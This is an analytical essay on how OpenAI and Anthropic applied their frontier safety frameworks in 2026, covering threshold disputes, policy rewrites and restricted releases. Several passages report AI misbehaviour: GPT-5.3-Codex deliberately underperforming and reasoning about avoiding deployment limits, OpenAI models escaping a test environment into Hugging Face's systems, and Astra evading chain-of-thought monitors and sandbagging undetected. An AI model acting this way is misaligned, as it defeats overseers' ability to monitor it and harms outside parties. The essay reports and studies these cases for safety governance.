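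OpenAI's reading has some support. If a risk arises only when two abilities occur together, it makes sense to require the safeguard only then. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute began, Zach Stein-Perlman read the cell much as the Midas Project does but qualified his reading with "probably". Under the framework, a model's lack of autonomy is also one way to satisfy the misalignment standard.

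That last provision hurts OpenAI's case as much as it helps. If lack of autonomy is one way to meet the standard, then the standard most naturally applies to every High model, and OpenAI must show that the model lacks autonomy. Under the framework, tests of long-range autonomy would serve this purpose. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of this kind and relied on stand-ins such as Terminal-Bench, which measures how well a model works at a computer's command line. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which reviews a model's actions afterward, would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about whether the missing safeguards were required.

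OpenAI's framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack. OpenAI had just said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex automates cyber operations from end to end. The two abilities are not identical, because a person might still direct an automated attack or handle the parts that involve deceiving people. But they overlap so heavily that serious doubt about one should create doubt about the other. OpenAI activated the cyber safeguards it had ready because it could not rule out the cyber capability. Autonomy would have required safeguards OpenAI did not have, and there it applied a standard closer to requiring positive evidence, noting that it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability.

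Tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, give some reason for concern. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on tasks in which testers told it to sabotage machine-learning work, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo found that the model rarely deceived anyone unprompted, but it sometimes deliberately underperformed on capability questions, and in some cases its reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's argument about autonomy rests mainly on what the model is unable to do, and Apollo warned that gains like the one on the sabotage tasks may weaken safety arguments of this kind.

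The Midas Project has the better case on the wording alone. A court might not call the omission a violation, though, since OpenAI can point to the risk cell and say that it interpreted its own document reasonably. California's Attorney General is responsible for enforcement, and the office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that some experts thought the models had reached Critical. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, returned to the older complaint, saying that the models had clearly shown long-range autonomy and asking where the safeguards were now. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI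 already treated as High in cybersecurity. By July, then, even the narrow reading of the framework appeared to require protections against misalignment. The incident doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy in February.

### When a precaution creates a duty

The allegation against OpenAI depended on the High designation. OpenAI had found GPT-5.2-Codex below High, so the framework's requirements for High models did not apply to it. If OpenAI had also found GPT-5.3-Codex below High, a critic would have had to show that the finding was wrong without knowing the pass marks. Once OpenAI designated the model High, the critic could compare the required safeguards with the ones in place.

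OpenAI could have argued that a precautionary label creates no duty, because its framework attaches requirements to models that *reach* High and it had not established that GPT-5.3-Codex did. Its published replies did not make this argument, which would have fitted badly with Altman's statement and with the system card's announcement that OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards". SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so a developer that claims a threshold's safeguards but applies only some of them may create a second legal problem.

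This gives developers a new reason to avoid the threshold. Before the law took effect, a company that applied most of a threshold's safeguards as a precaution could expect some praise and perhaps some criticism for omitting the rest. Now the omission may be a violation, while a company that finds its model below the threshold and applies no safeguards is harder to challenge. A cautious lawyer might advise against labeling a model High until every required safeguard is ready.

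The legal pressure is still weak. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company she notes was valued at $730 billion. OpenAI was probably more worried about being accused of breaking its own rules than about the fine.

Companies can also reduce their legal risk by promising less. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it that defines risk tiers but ties no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed policy remained voluntary. This arrangement would let the company activate safeguards as a precaution with less legal risk, but it leaves little to enforce under SB 53.

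OpenAI would be more open if its binding framework stated which safeguards a precautionary label activates and which are required only after a finding. On launch day, OpenAI published a promise to clarify the framework's rule on autonomy in future versions. By then, it had been legally required to follow the existing text for a month.

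## Anthropic's higher thresholds and the pressure to declare them uncrossed

When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its next set of capability thresholds began to matter, because its policy let it release an ASL-3 model only after confirming that the model was far enough below them. The company had not defined all the safeguards that these thresholds would require, and Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, did not think it could build them in time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he describes strong pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy so that crossing a threshold would no longer oblige it to stop work, and in November it announced that it had met one.

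### The thresholds above ASL-3

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained one higher threshold for weapons, CBRN-4, and two for automated AI research, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5.

Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold concerned help to state weapons programs. Under its working definition, a model crossed the threshold if it enabled a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

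AI R&D-4 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. AI R&D-5 was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. It estimated that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year and improvements made after training a factor of 3, for combined growth of about 35-fold a year. Anthropic would consider AI R&D-5 reached if it observed or projected two years of such growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35).

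The two research thresholds required very different safeguards. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already introduced for Opus 4, and an "affirmative case". In this written argument, the company identifies the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them to an acceptable level. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the model's weights from theft by states. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 protections against both theft and misuse.

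### Why these were blocking requirements

Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to Karnofsky, its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds within two years. He thought Anthropic could have security that would withstand state attackers by then only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

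Karnofsky and Anthropic both support this view with a report by the research institute RAND. The report's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. RAND calls SL5 "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would take help from the national security community.

The quotation supports the argument less than it seems to. GovAI equates Anthropic's old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level down, and Anthropic's own 2026 recommendations for these capabilities also refer to SL4. Version 2.2 did warn that AI R&D-5 might need more than ASL-4. But for the minimum that the policy required, the claim that Anthropic could not comply depends on Karnofsky's estimate of the time available. The first commenter under his post, a critic with an amateur background in computer security, agrees with him and had repeatedly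 told Anthropic employees that they could not achieve this level of protection.

Under a footnote in the policy, Anthropic might also lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic would therefore have had to choose between stopping work and announcing that it was going ahead with a dangerous technology, but only if it found that its own model had crossed a threshold.

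### Karnofsky's testimony

Karnofsky writes that declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could have been "extremely damaging to the company" with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. But he adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls". He does not describe a particular model or meeting.

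He is a good witness to the existence of the pressure because he advised the Responsible Scaling Officer and helped write the company's account of its ASL-3 safeguards. The admission is also awkward for his employer, since it gives outsiders a reason to doubt every negative finding Anthropic published under the old policy.

But Karnofsky also had a reason to emphasize the pressure, since greater pressure strengthened his case for replacing the old policy. He had been pushing for the new policy since February 2025 and led the work on it, and one of his main arguments was that the old one distorted risk assessment.

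Karnofsky's belief that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls deserves less weight, because people under such pressure may not notice how it affects their choices. His closeness to the process helps him describe it but makes him a poor judge of whether it stayed fair. His belief also slightly weakens his argument for reform, because if the assessments stayed reasonable under enormous pressure, damage to them was still only a risk. He replies in part that the old policy was already distorting the company's work every day, and that the problem would grow as models improved.

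Karnofsky explains the difference between ASL-3 and the higher levels by saying that a public commitment works best when it sets an "ambitious but achievable" target. Protection against jailbreaks was such a target. Anthropic had to build classifiers into its products, keep them cheap enough to run, handle complaints about false alarms, decide who deserved an exemption and get partners that host its models to do the same. Many of the people involved had other priorities. He thinks the company would not have reached the same level of protection without the policy, though he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

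ASL-3 security was a less clear success. Some employees thought it required protecting the weights from technically skilled colleagues with authorized access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded such insiders, and he believes Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without its new limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic adopted the lower standard when it rewrote the footnote on insiders in May 2025.

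He writes that the urgency disappeared with ASL-4. The company could try unlikely ideas that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

Karnofsky's account suggests that a company will declare a threshold crossed when it can meet the requirements and will be tempted to deny it when it can't. Anthropic's staff, executives and policy were largely the same in both cases. But the contrast doesn't prove his point, because the higher thresholds describe much more dangerous models, so an entirely honest company would also have found more models below CBRN-4 than below CBRN-3.

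### The findings on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult", as it had noted in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Part of the difficulty came from how the threshold was defined. Version 2.2 let Anthropic conclude that a model was below both research thresholds if it could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. That is easy to test but only helps with weaker models. For stronger ones, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could replace a junior researcher, which no single benchmark can establish.

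Anthropic's doubts were in tension with its rule-out standard, which required it to show that its models were sufficiently far below the threshold. It had not quite conceded that it could no longer show this, but doing so was getting harder with each new model.

Anthropic took on some of the AI R&D-4 requirements early. When it launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Such a report includes much of the same material as the affirmative case that AI R&D-4 required. ASL-3 security was already in place, so finding that a model had crossed the threshold would have added little to Anthropic's workload. Google similarly applied most of the safeguards for one of its thresholds to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think without ever declaring that the model had reached it.

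The episode is therefore a poor check on Karnofsky's testimony. He was describing pressure over CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, thresholds that would have stopped the company if crossed. Anthropic publicly struggled with AI R&D-4, which would not have stopped it, so it could be candid about its uncertainty with fairly little at stake. It also tested its ASL-3 models against CBRN-4, but it designed and interpreted those tests itself.

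### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moves security that can withstand state attackers into the second group, which Anthropic does not promise to carry out alone.

| Version 2.2 | Main safeguards required | Version 3.0 | What Anthropic plans to do on its own |
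| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN-3 | ASL-3 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| CBRN-4 | ASL-4 expected | Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threat |
| AI R&D-4 | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case | No direct successor | – |
| AI R&D-5 | At least ASL-4 security; affirmative case expected | Automated R&D | Security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and external review |
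| – | – | High-stakes sabotage | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk |

None of the unilateral plans is a blocking requirement like the old ones. Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines by the automated R&D threshold. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise lapses if it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, and it must match them. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. An April revision clarified that Anthropic could still pause at other times.

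Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and whether its models' benefits justify their risks. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals are already creating similar dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body, must approve the report.

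Karnofsky expects Anthropic to be more honest in these reports because no conclusion will automatically stop its work. The reports still carry some burdens. An outside reviewer must examine the full report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, and the reviewer may publish criticism that Anthropic can't easily answer without revealing secrets. Karnofsky says he would ideally have required this review at a somewhat lower level of capability but didn't, partly for lack of time.

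### Rewriting the policy as a way of avoiding the threshold

The central argument in version 3.0 is that one company's restraint may not reduce total risk. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence over safety research and policy. Karnofsky adds that pausing alone in the current political climate would make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its rivals.

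He also explains why Anthropic didn't keep the old policy and use the escape clause when it needed to. He doubts that using the clause would have alarmed anyone, and thinks other developers would have learned that they could scrap a safety commitment once it became inconvenient. A last-minute change would have sent a worse signal than one made in advance.

Critics reply that people had relied on the old commitments. The first commenter under his post reports that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. The commenter had also correctly predicted that Anthropic would change the ASL-4 security requirement before having to meet it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but believes that breaking them has made future coordination harder. In a companion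 post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also relays the commentator aysja's argument that it counts against self-governance if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause.

That last argument is hard to answer. Anthropic asked the public to accept its judgment about when its models became dangerous, and one of the people closest to that judgment then explained that the consequences of a positive finding had put severe pressure on it. Removing those consequences may improve the judgment, but it also makes the judgment much less useful.

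Still, version 3.0 mainly changed what follows when Anthropic declares that a model has crossed a threshold, which makes a declaration easier. This differs from avoiding the threshold in the strict sense, but the risk of stolen weights is the same, because either way the company can continue without security that could stop a state. With Anthropic's approach, the public may at least learn that the model is dangerous.

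Dropping AI R&D-4 is closer to real avoidance. Anthropic removed this threshold, along with its commitment to write an affirmative case, two weeks after acknowledging that crossing it was getting hard to rule out. Karnofsky had long campaigned for a new policy, so the company probably did not act mainly to escape this one finding. It also gained little, since it was already writing sabotage reports and created a new threshold for sabotage. But Anthropic will no longer formally determine whether later models reached the old AI R&D-4.

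GovAI's two reviewers began with a somewhat negative view and became more positive as they studied the policy. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a frank Risk Report will not alarm the public the way a pause would. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes no company can solve the problem alone. But they value the new reports and goals, and they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think openly dropping the commitment is better than keeping it and later invoking the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. Their final judgment depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond.

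Karnofsky shares their doubt about a pause and does not believe that any frontier company would significantly slow its work unilaterally because of a policy like this. If he is right, the blocking requirement was never likely to halt development. The pressure at Anthropic would then have come from the prospect of publicly breaking a famous promise. That would harm the company less than halting development, but the prospect was evidently enough to affect the people making the assessments.

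### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has treated CB-1 as reached since the change, so the ASL-3 protections remain in force. CB-2 has been more contentious. The February version of that threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19.

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). To cross it, a model must now be able to substitute for scarce human expertise. A well-resourced team must be able to use the model to carry out the whole process, from designing a new biological or chemical agent to releasing it, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programs.

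Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. This wording is close to the first half of the February definition. Under that definition, Anthropic would have had to argue mainly that the possible harm was not large enough to cross the threshold. Under the May definition, it could also argue that the model helped experts without replacing the best of them.

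The timing is similar to that of May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before launching Opus 4. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company's Claude Opus 4.8 system card described the new wording as a clarification and not a substantive change. In its changelog, the company wrote that the update "revises" the threshold to match the danger more closely.

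Anthropic has a reasonable defence. The new definition is much like the working definition of CBRN-4 from 2025, which also involved new PhDs performing at a world-class level. The company lowered the threshold in one respect, since the weapon now only has to be as harmful as COVID-19. It also uses the AI models of 2023 as a fixed baseline, so it can't dismiss a new model's help by pointing to what the previous one could do.

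Anthropic also had less to gain from a negative finding than a year earlier. Crossing CBRN-4 would have required it to meet a security standard it considered out of reach. Crossing CB-2 means extending existing protections to more kinds of requests, which would probably inconvenience more legitimate biologists but would not stop a launch. In September, Anthropic again treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as uncrossed, this time for Claude Opus 5.5. If fear of a blocking requirement had been the only reason for negative findings, they should have become rarer once the requirement was gone. The simplest explanation for why they continued is that the models were below the threshold. Another is that even a modest burden can influence a close decision.

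### The threshold that Anthropic declared

Anthropic revised its automated R&D threshold in April and again in July. The July threshold is reached if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, with automation as a plausible cause of much of the increase.

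The second route excludes an important case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it wants to detect progress that is starting to reinforce itself. That aim is defensible, but it means a company could automate much of its research without reaching the threshold.

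Anthropic soon found that it had met the threshold despite the narrower wording. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had warned investors in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the prospectus to say that it had determined the threshold was met. Anthropic reached this conclusion from its expectations about later models and the pace of its work as a whole, not from the performance of the models it already had.

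Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, had placed that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. In the February version of the policy, the threshold depended on whether *a model* could compress two years of progress into one. The later wording let Anthropic declare the threshold met without finding that any existing model had reached it.

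This is the best evidence for Karnofsky's theory. Version 2.2 also counted projected acceleration, so a similar forecast in 2025 could have obliged Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft by states before continuing. Anthropic dropped that obligation, and less than nine months later it declared the corresponding threshold crossed based on a forecast, though it could have waited for a model that clearly qualified.

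The new requirements were also achievable. By April, Anthropic had launched the security research projects required by its plan for the threshold. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that on 6 October, almost three months early, it completed another part of the plan, an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic judged the system at least as good at this as the outside participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic set that goal, chose the comparison and assessed the result itself, so the early finish may mean only that the target was easy. But it fits the pattern of a company that declares a threshold crossed once it has much of the response ready.

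Other differences between 2025 and 2026 could explain the declaration. The models had improved, and the definition had changed twice. Anthropic also made the announcement in a document for investors, where concealing what it expected could have caused legal trouble and faster research might sound like good news. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, still condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report on the activation.

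## Restricted releases: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In most of the cases so far, the developer launched its model without a known delay and blocked a narrow class of requests. In two cases from 2026, the developer appeared to give up more. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from the general public. In August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its next flagship model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached that level, the first time it had placed any model there.

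### A limit that no threshold required

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only through Project Glasswing, a program for securing widely used software. The participants included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

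Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected other developers' models to gain similar abilities soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. It also wanted better safeguards against the model's most dangerous outputs before offering such models widely.

Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction. The thresholds in version 3.0 cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research and sabotage, but not cyberattacks, and Anthropic said in the model's system card that the decision was not based on the policy. So the restriction was not, strictly speaking, a precautionary activation, because the policy had no cyberattack threshold whose safeguards Anthropic could have applied early.

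Anthropic could have released Claude Mythos Preview without restrictions and without breaking a promise or disputing a test result, so the wording of its policy can't explain why it restricted the release. But the company had no trigger to declare, so it wasn't tempted to avoid one. The episode therefore doesn't show how Anthropic would judge a model whose test results could force it to stop work. Anthropic was also free to lift the restriction at any time.

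The strictest form of the restriction lasted about two months. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called that launch "deliberately more conservative".

Anthropic gave up sales to ordinary customers during those months, and it promised Glasswing participants up to $100 million in free usage. But the participants included some of the world's largest software buyers, and Anthropic planned to charge them once the credits ran out. If Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone, it gave up less revenue than it appears to have.

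### What Critical means and requires

OpenAI did have a formal cyber threshold. Under its 2025 framework, a model equipped with tools is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

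High mainly concerns a greater volume of existing attacks, while OpenAI reserves Critical for abilities that create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have most of the safeguards for High in place when it releases a model or uses it widely inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because it could harm OpenAI or others while still in training.

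OpenAI's framework halts development of a Critical model until the company has written a safeguard standard and has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The length of the halt depends on OpenAI, which could lift it as soon as its own leadership considered the safeguards adequate. Anthropic's higher thresholds would have required security against state attackers, and Anthropic thought this security might take years to build.

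### From doubt to designation

OpenAI acted quickly on its first doubts. On 7 August, it announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. Its framework let the Safety Advisory Group decide when to order deeper tests, so OpenAI could have investigated for weeks before saying anything. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

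| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What it still held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical | Internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and plans to change its framework | Its largest planned training run and many research tasks |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | Some smaller experimental runs |
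| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Advanced cybersecurity work, except for a small group of testers |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | The same |

OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra in August, and its framework did not clearly require it to. The framework requires a halt once a model has reached Critical, and it has no rule-out clause for doubtful cases. When OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, it must add protections during development. OpenAI added them for Astra and stopped any work that lacked them.

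The burden of this step is hard to separate from that of the July break-in at Hugging Face by other OpenAI models. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to that incident, which did not involve Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, because of Astra, the company extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of the model with tools, and applied its strictest security rules to all Astra work. OpenAI was thus already rebuilding its research systems when the doubt about Astra arose, which made that doubt easier to act on.

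The July incident also made clearing Astra riskier for OpenAI. If the company had cleared the model and it had then broken into someone else's systems, few people would have accepted that the company's tests had been reassuring. California sued OpenAI in November over the July attack and called it "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI could not have known about this suit in August, but it could easily have foreseen the anger a second breach would cause.

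By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

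OpenAI could still have called its results alarming but not yet sufficient, much as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro's cyber results. The definition refers to flaws of *all* severities in *many* critical systems, while OpenAI's published examples of completed attacks involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI said that its investigation as a whole supported the designation.

The timing of the designation is less impressive. OpenAI declared Astra Critical in the same post in which it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. For the previous 25 days, it had said only that it could not rule out that level, so it never had to say that it possessed a Critical model without adequate safeguards. The company may have needed those weeks to finish its tests. It may also have found the designation easier to make once it would no longer block a launch. OpenAI followed the same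 order in 2025, when it first rated a model High in biology once the safeguards were ready. This time, though, it disclosed its doubts and accepted some of the burden while the safeguards were unfinished.

### New safeguards under the old framework

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before releasing Astra, but it does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. In May it had issued a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new laws, which left the older framework in place. In August, OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. But when OpenAI designated Astra two weeks later, it used the April 2025 definition almost word for word. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier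 AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise the framework again before any of its models became Critical. The first Critical model arrived before that revision, so the framework had no general Critical standard at the time. OpenAI instead described the standard in blog posts and a system card as it prepared the model for launch. It did not clearly break its word, because the 2025 statement was a forecast and not a promise.

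OpenAI knew by early August that Astra might be Critical and was already planning to rewrite the relevant document, but it did not raise the threshold or delete the duty to halt before making its decision. It judged Astra by a definition it had written more than a year earlier. This is evidence against one form of threshold avoidance, in which a developer changes the rules before deciding whether a model meets them.

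OpenAI states that Astra's safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. It does not state how reliable the safeguards must be. If OpenAI sets that standard while building them, the standard will tend to match what the company can build in time, even if everyone involved is sincere. Outsiders can judge whether the safeguards improved, but can't check them against a required level of reliability.

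OpenAI's safeguards improved with Astra. On the company's test of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also encrypted saved copies of the model. A new Astra model had to pass tests of whether it follows its developers' intentions, then spend an initial period in restricted use, before employees could use it widely as a coding agent.

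OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its written chain of thought, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to break rules in the first place, but six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. To its credit, OpenAI published these weaknesses itself, and they show how much judgment went into calling the safeguards sufficient.

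### What the precaution cost

The release began only 27 days after OpenAI's first announcement. The company describes the delay as "several weeks" but has not said when it would otherwise have launched Astra. The delay may have been shorter than 27 days, because Astra was still in testing on 7 August, or longer, if security work after the July incident had already pushed back the launch.

OpenAI published no estimate of lost revenue, but a 27-day delay costs about $74 million for every $1 billion a year that Astra would have added to revenue. The loss would be larger if customers signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime, and smaller if they only postponed their projects. Such a loss would be unwelcome, but it would hardly threaten the survival of a company that can raise money easily.

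The burden on research may have been heavier. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and many research tasks were still on hold at the time. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that however long it takes to bring training runs up to the new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". Such delays can affect several later models, although much of the security work would have followed the July incident even if Astra had been clearly below Critical.

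OpenAI's competitors did not pause when it did. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Companies in this market release new models every few weeks, so a unilateral month-long delay is a real concession.

Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the training and evaluation work it covers. The company runs a similar system whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, and acknowledges a "significant compute cost" without giving a figure. The 27-day delay, which made headlines, was about 7.4% of a year. If the overhead for customer use is also 20% and all of that use involves tools, monitoring would cost more than the delay within the first year as long as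 computing took up more than about 37% of the revenue from Astra. These assumptions are crude, but they suggest that the delay may not have been the largest cost.

Security professionals lost the most of any customers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released model handled defensive tasks, such as checking code for weaknesses, but would not write exploits. People who test a company's defences often need exploits to prove that a flaw matters. OpenAI initially reserved exploit writing for a small group of testers and planned to extend it to defenders through a vetting program called Daybreak Blue.

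Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might slow or stop other customers' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop. This matters commercially because long, unattended tasks are a major use of such a model. OpenAI did not say how often these interruptions happened.

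Despite these losses, OpenAI was able to release Astra two days after declaring it Critical. The company sold most of the model's abilities to ordinary customers and withheld mainly the most dangerous ones. Before the end of September, it had also released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an always-on agent that runs on Astra. Vetted customers later got access to more abilities. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* mentions that OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber to customers of another program, Daybreak Red, after it had found 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. For some of the excluded customers, the restriction therefore meant waiting and passing an identity check.

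The Critical designation was much less of an obstacle than expected from the 2025 text, which implied that a declaration would stop development for an unknown time. OpenAI continued part of the work, wrote the missing standard and was ready to launch within a month. Astra is therefore weaker evidence that a developer will accept a trigger whatever the consequences. But OpenAI could not have been sure on 7 August that it would recover so quickly, so its announcement that day is better evidence of restraint than the designation on 1 September.

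### The pauses after the release

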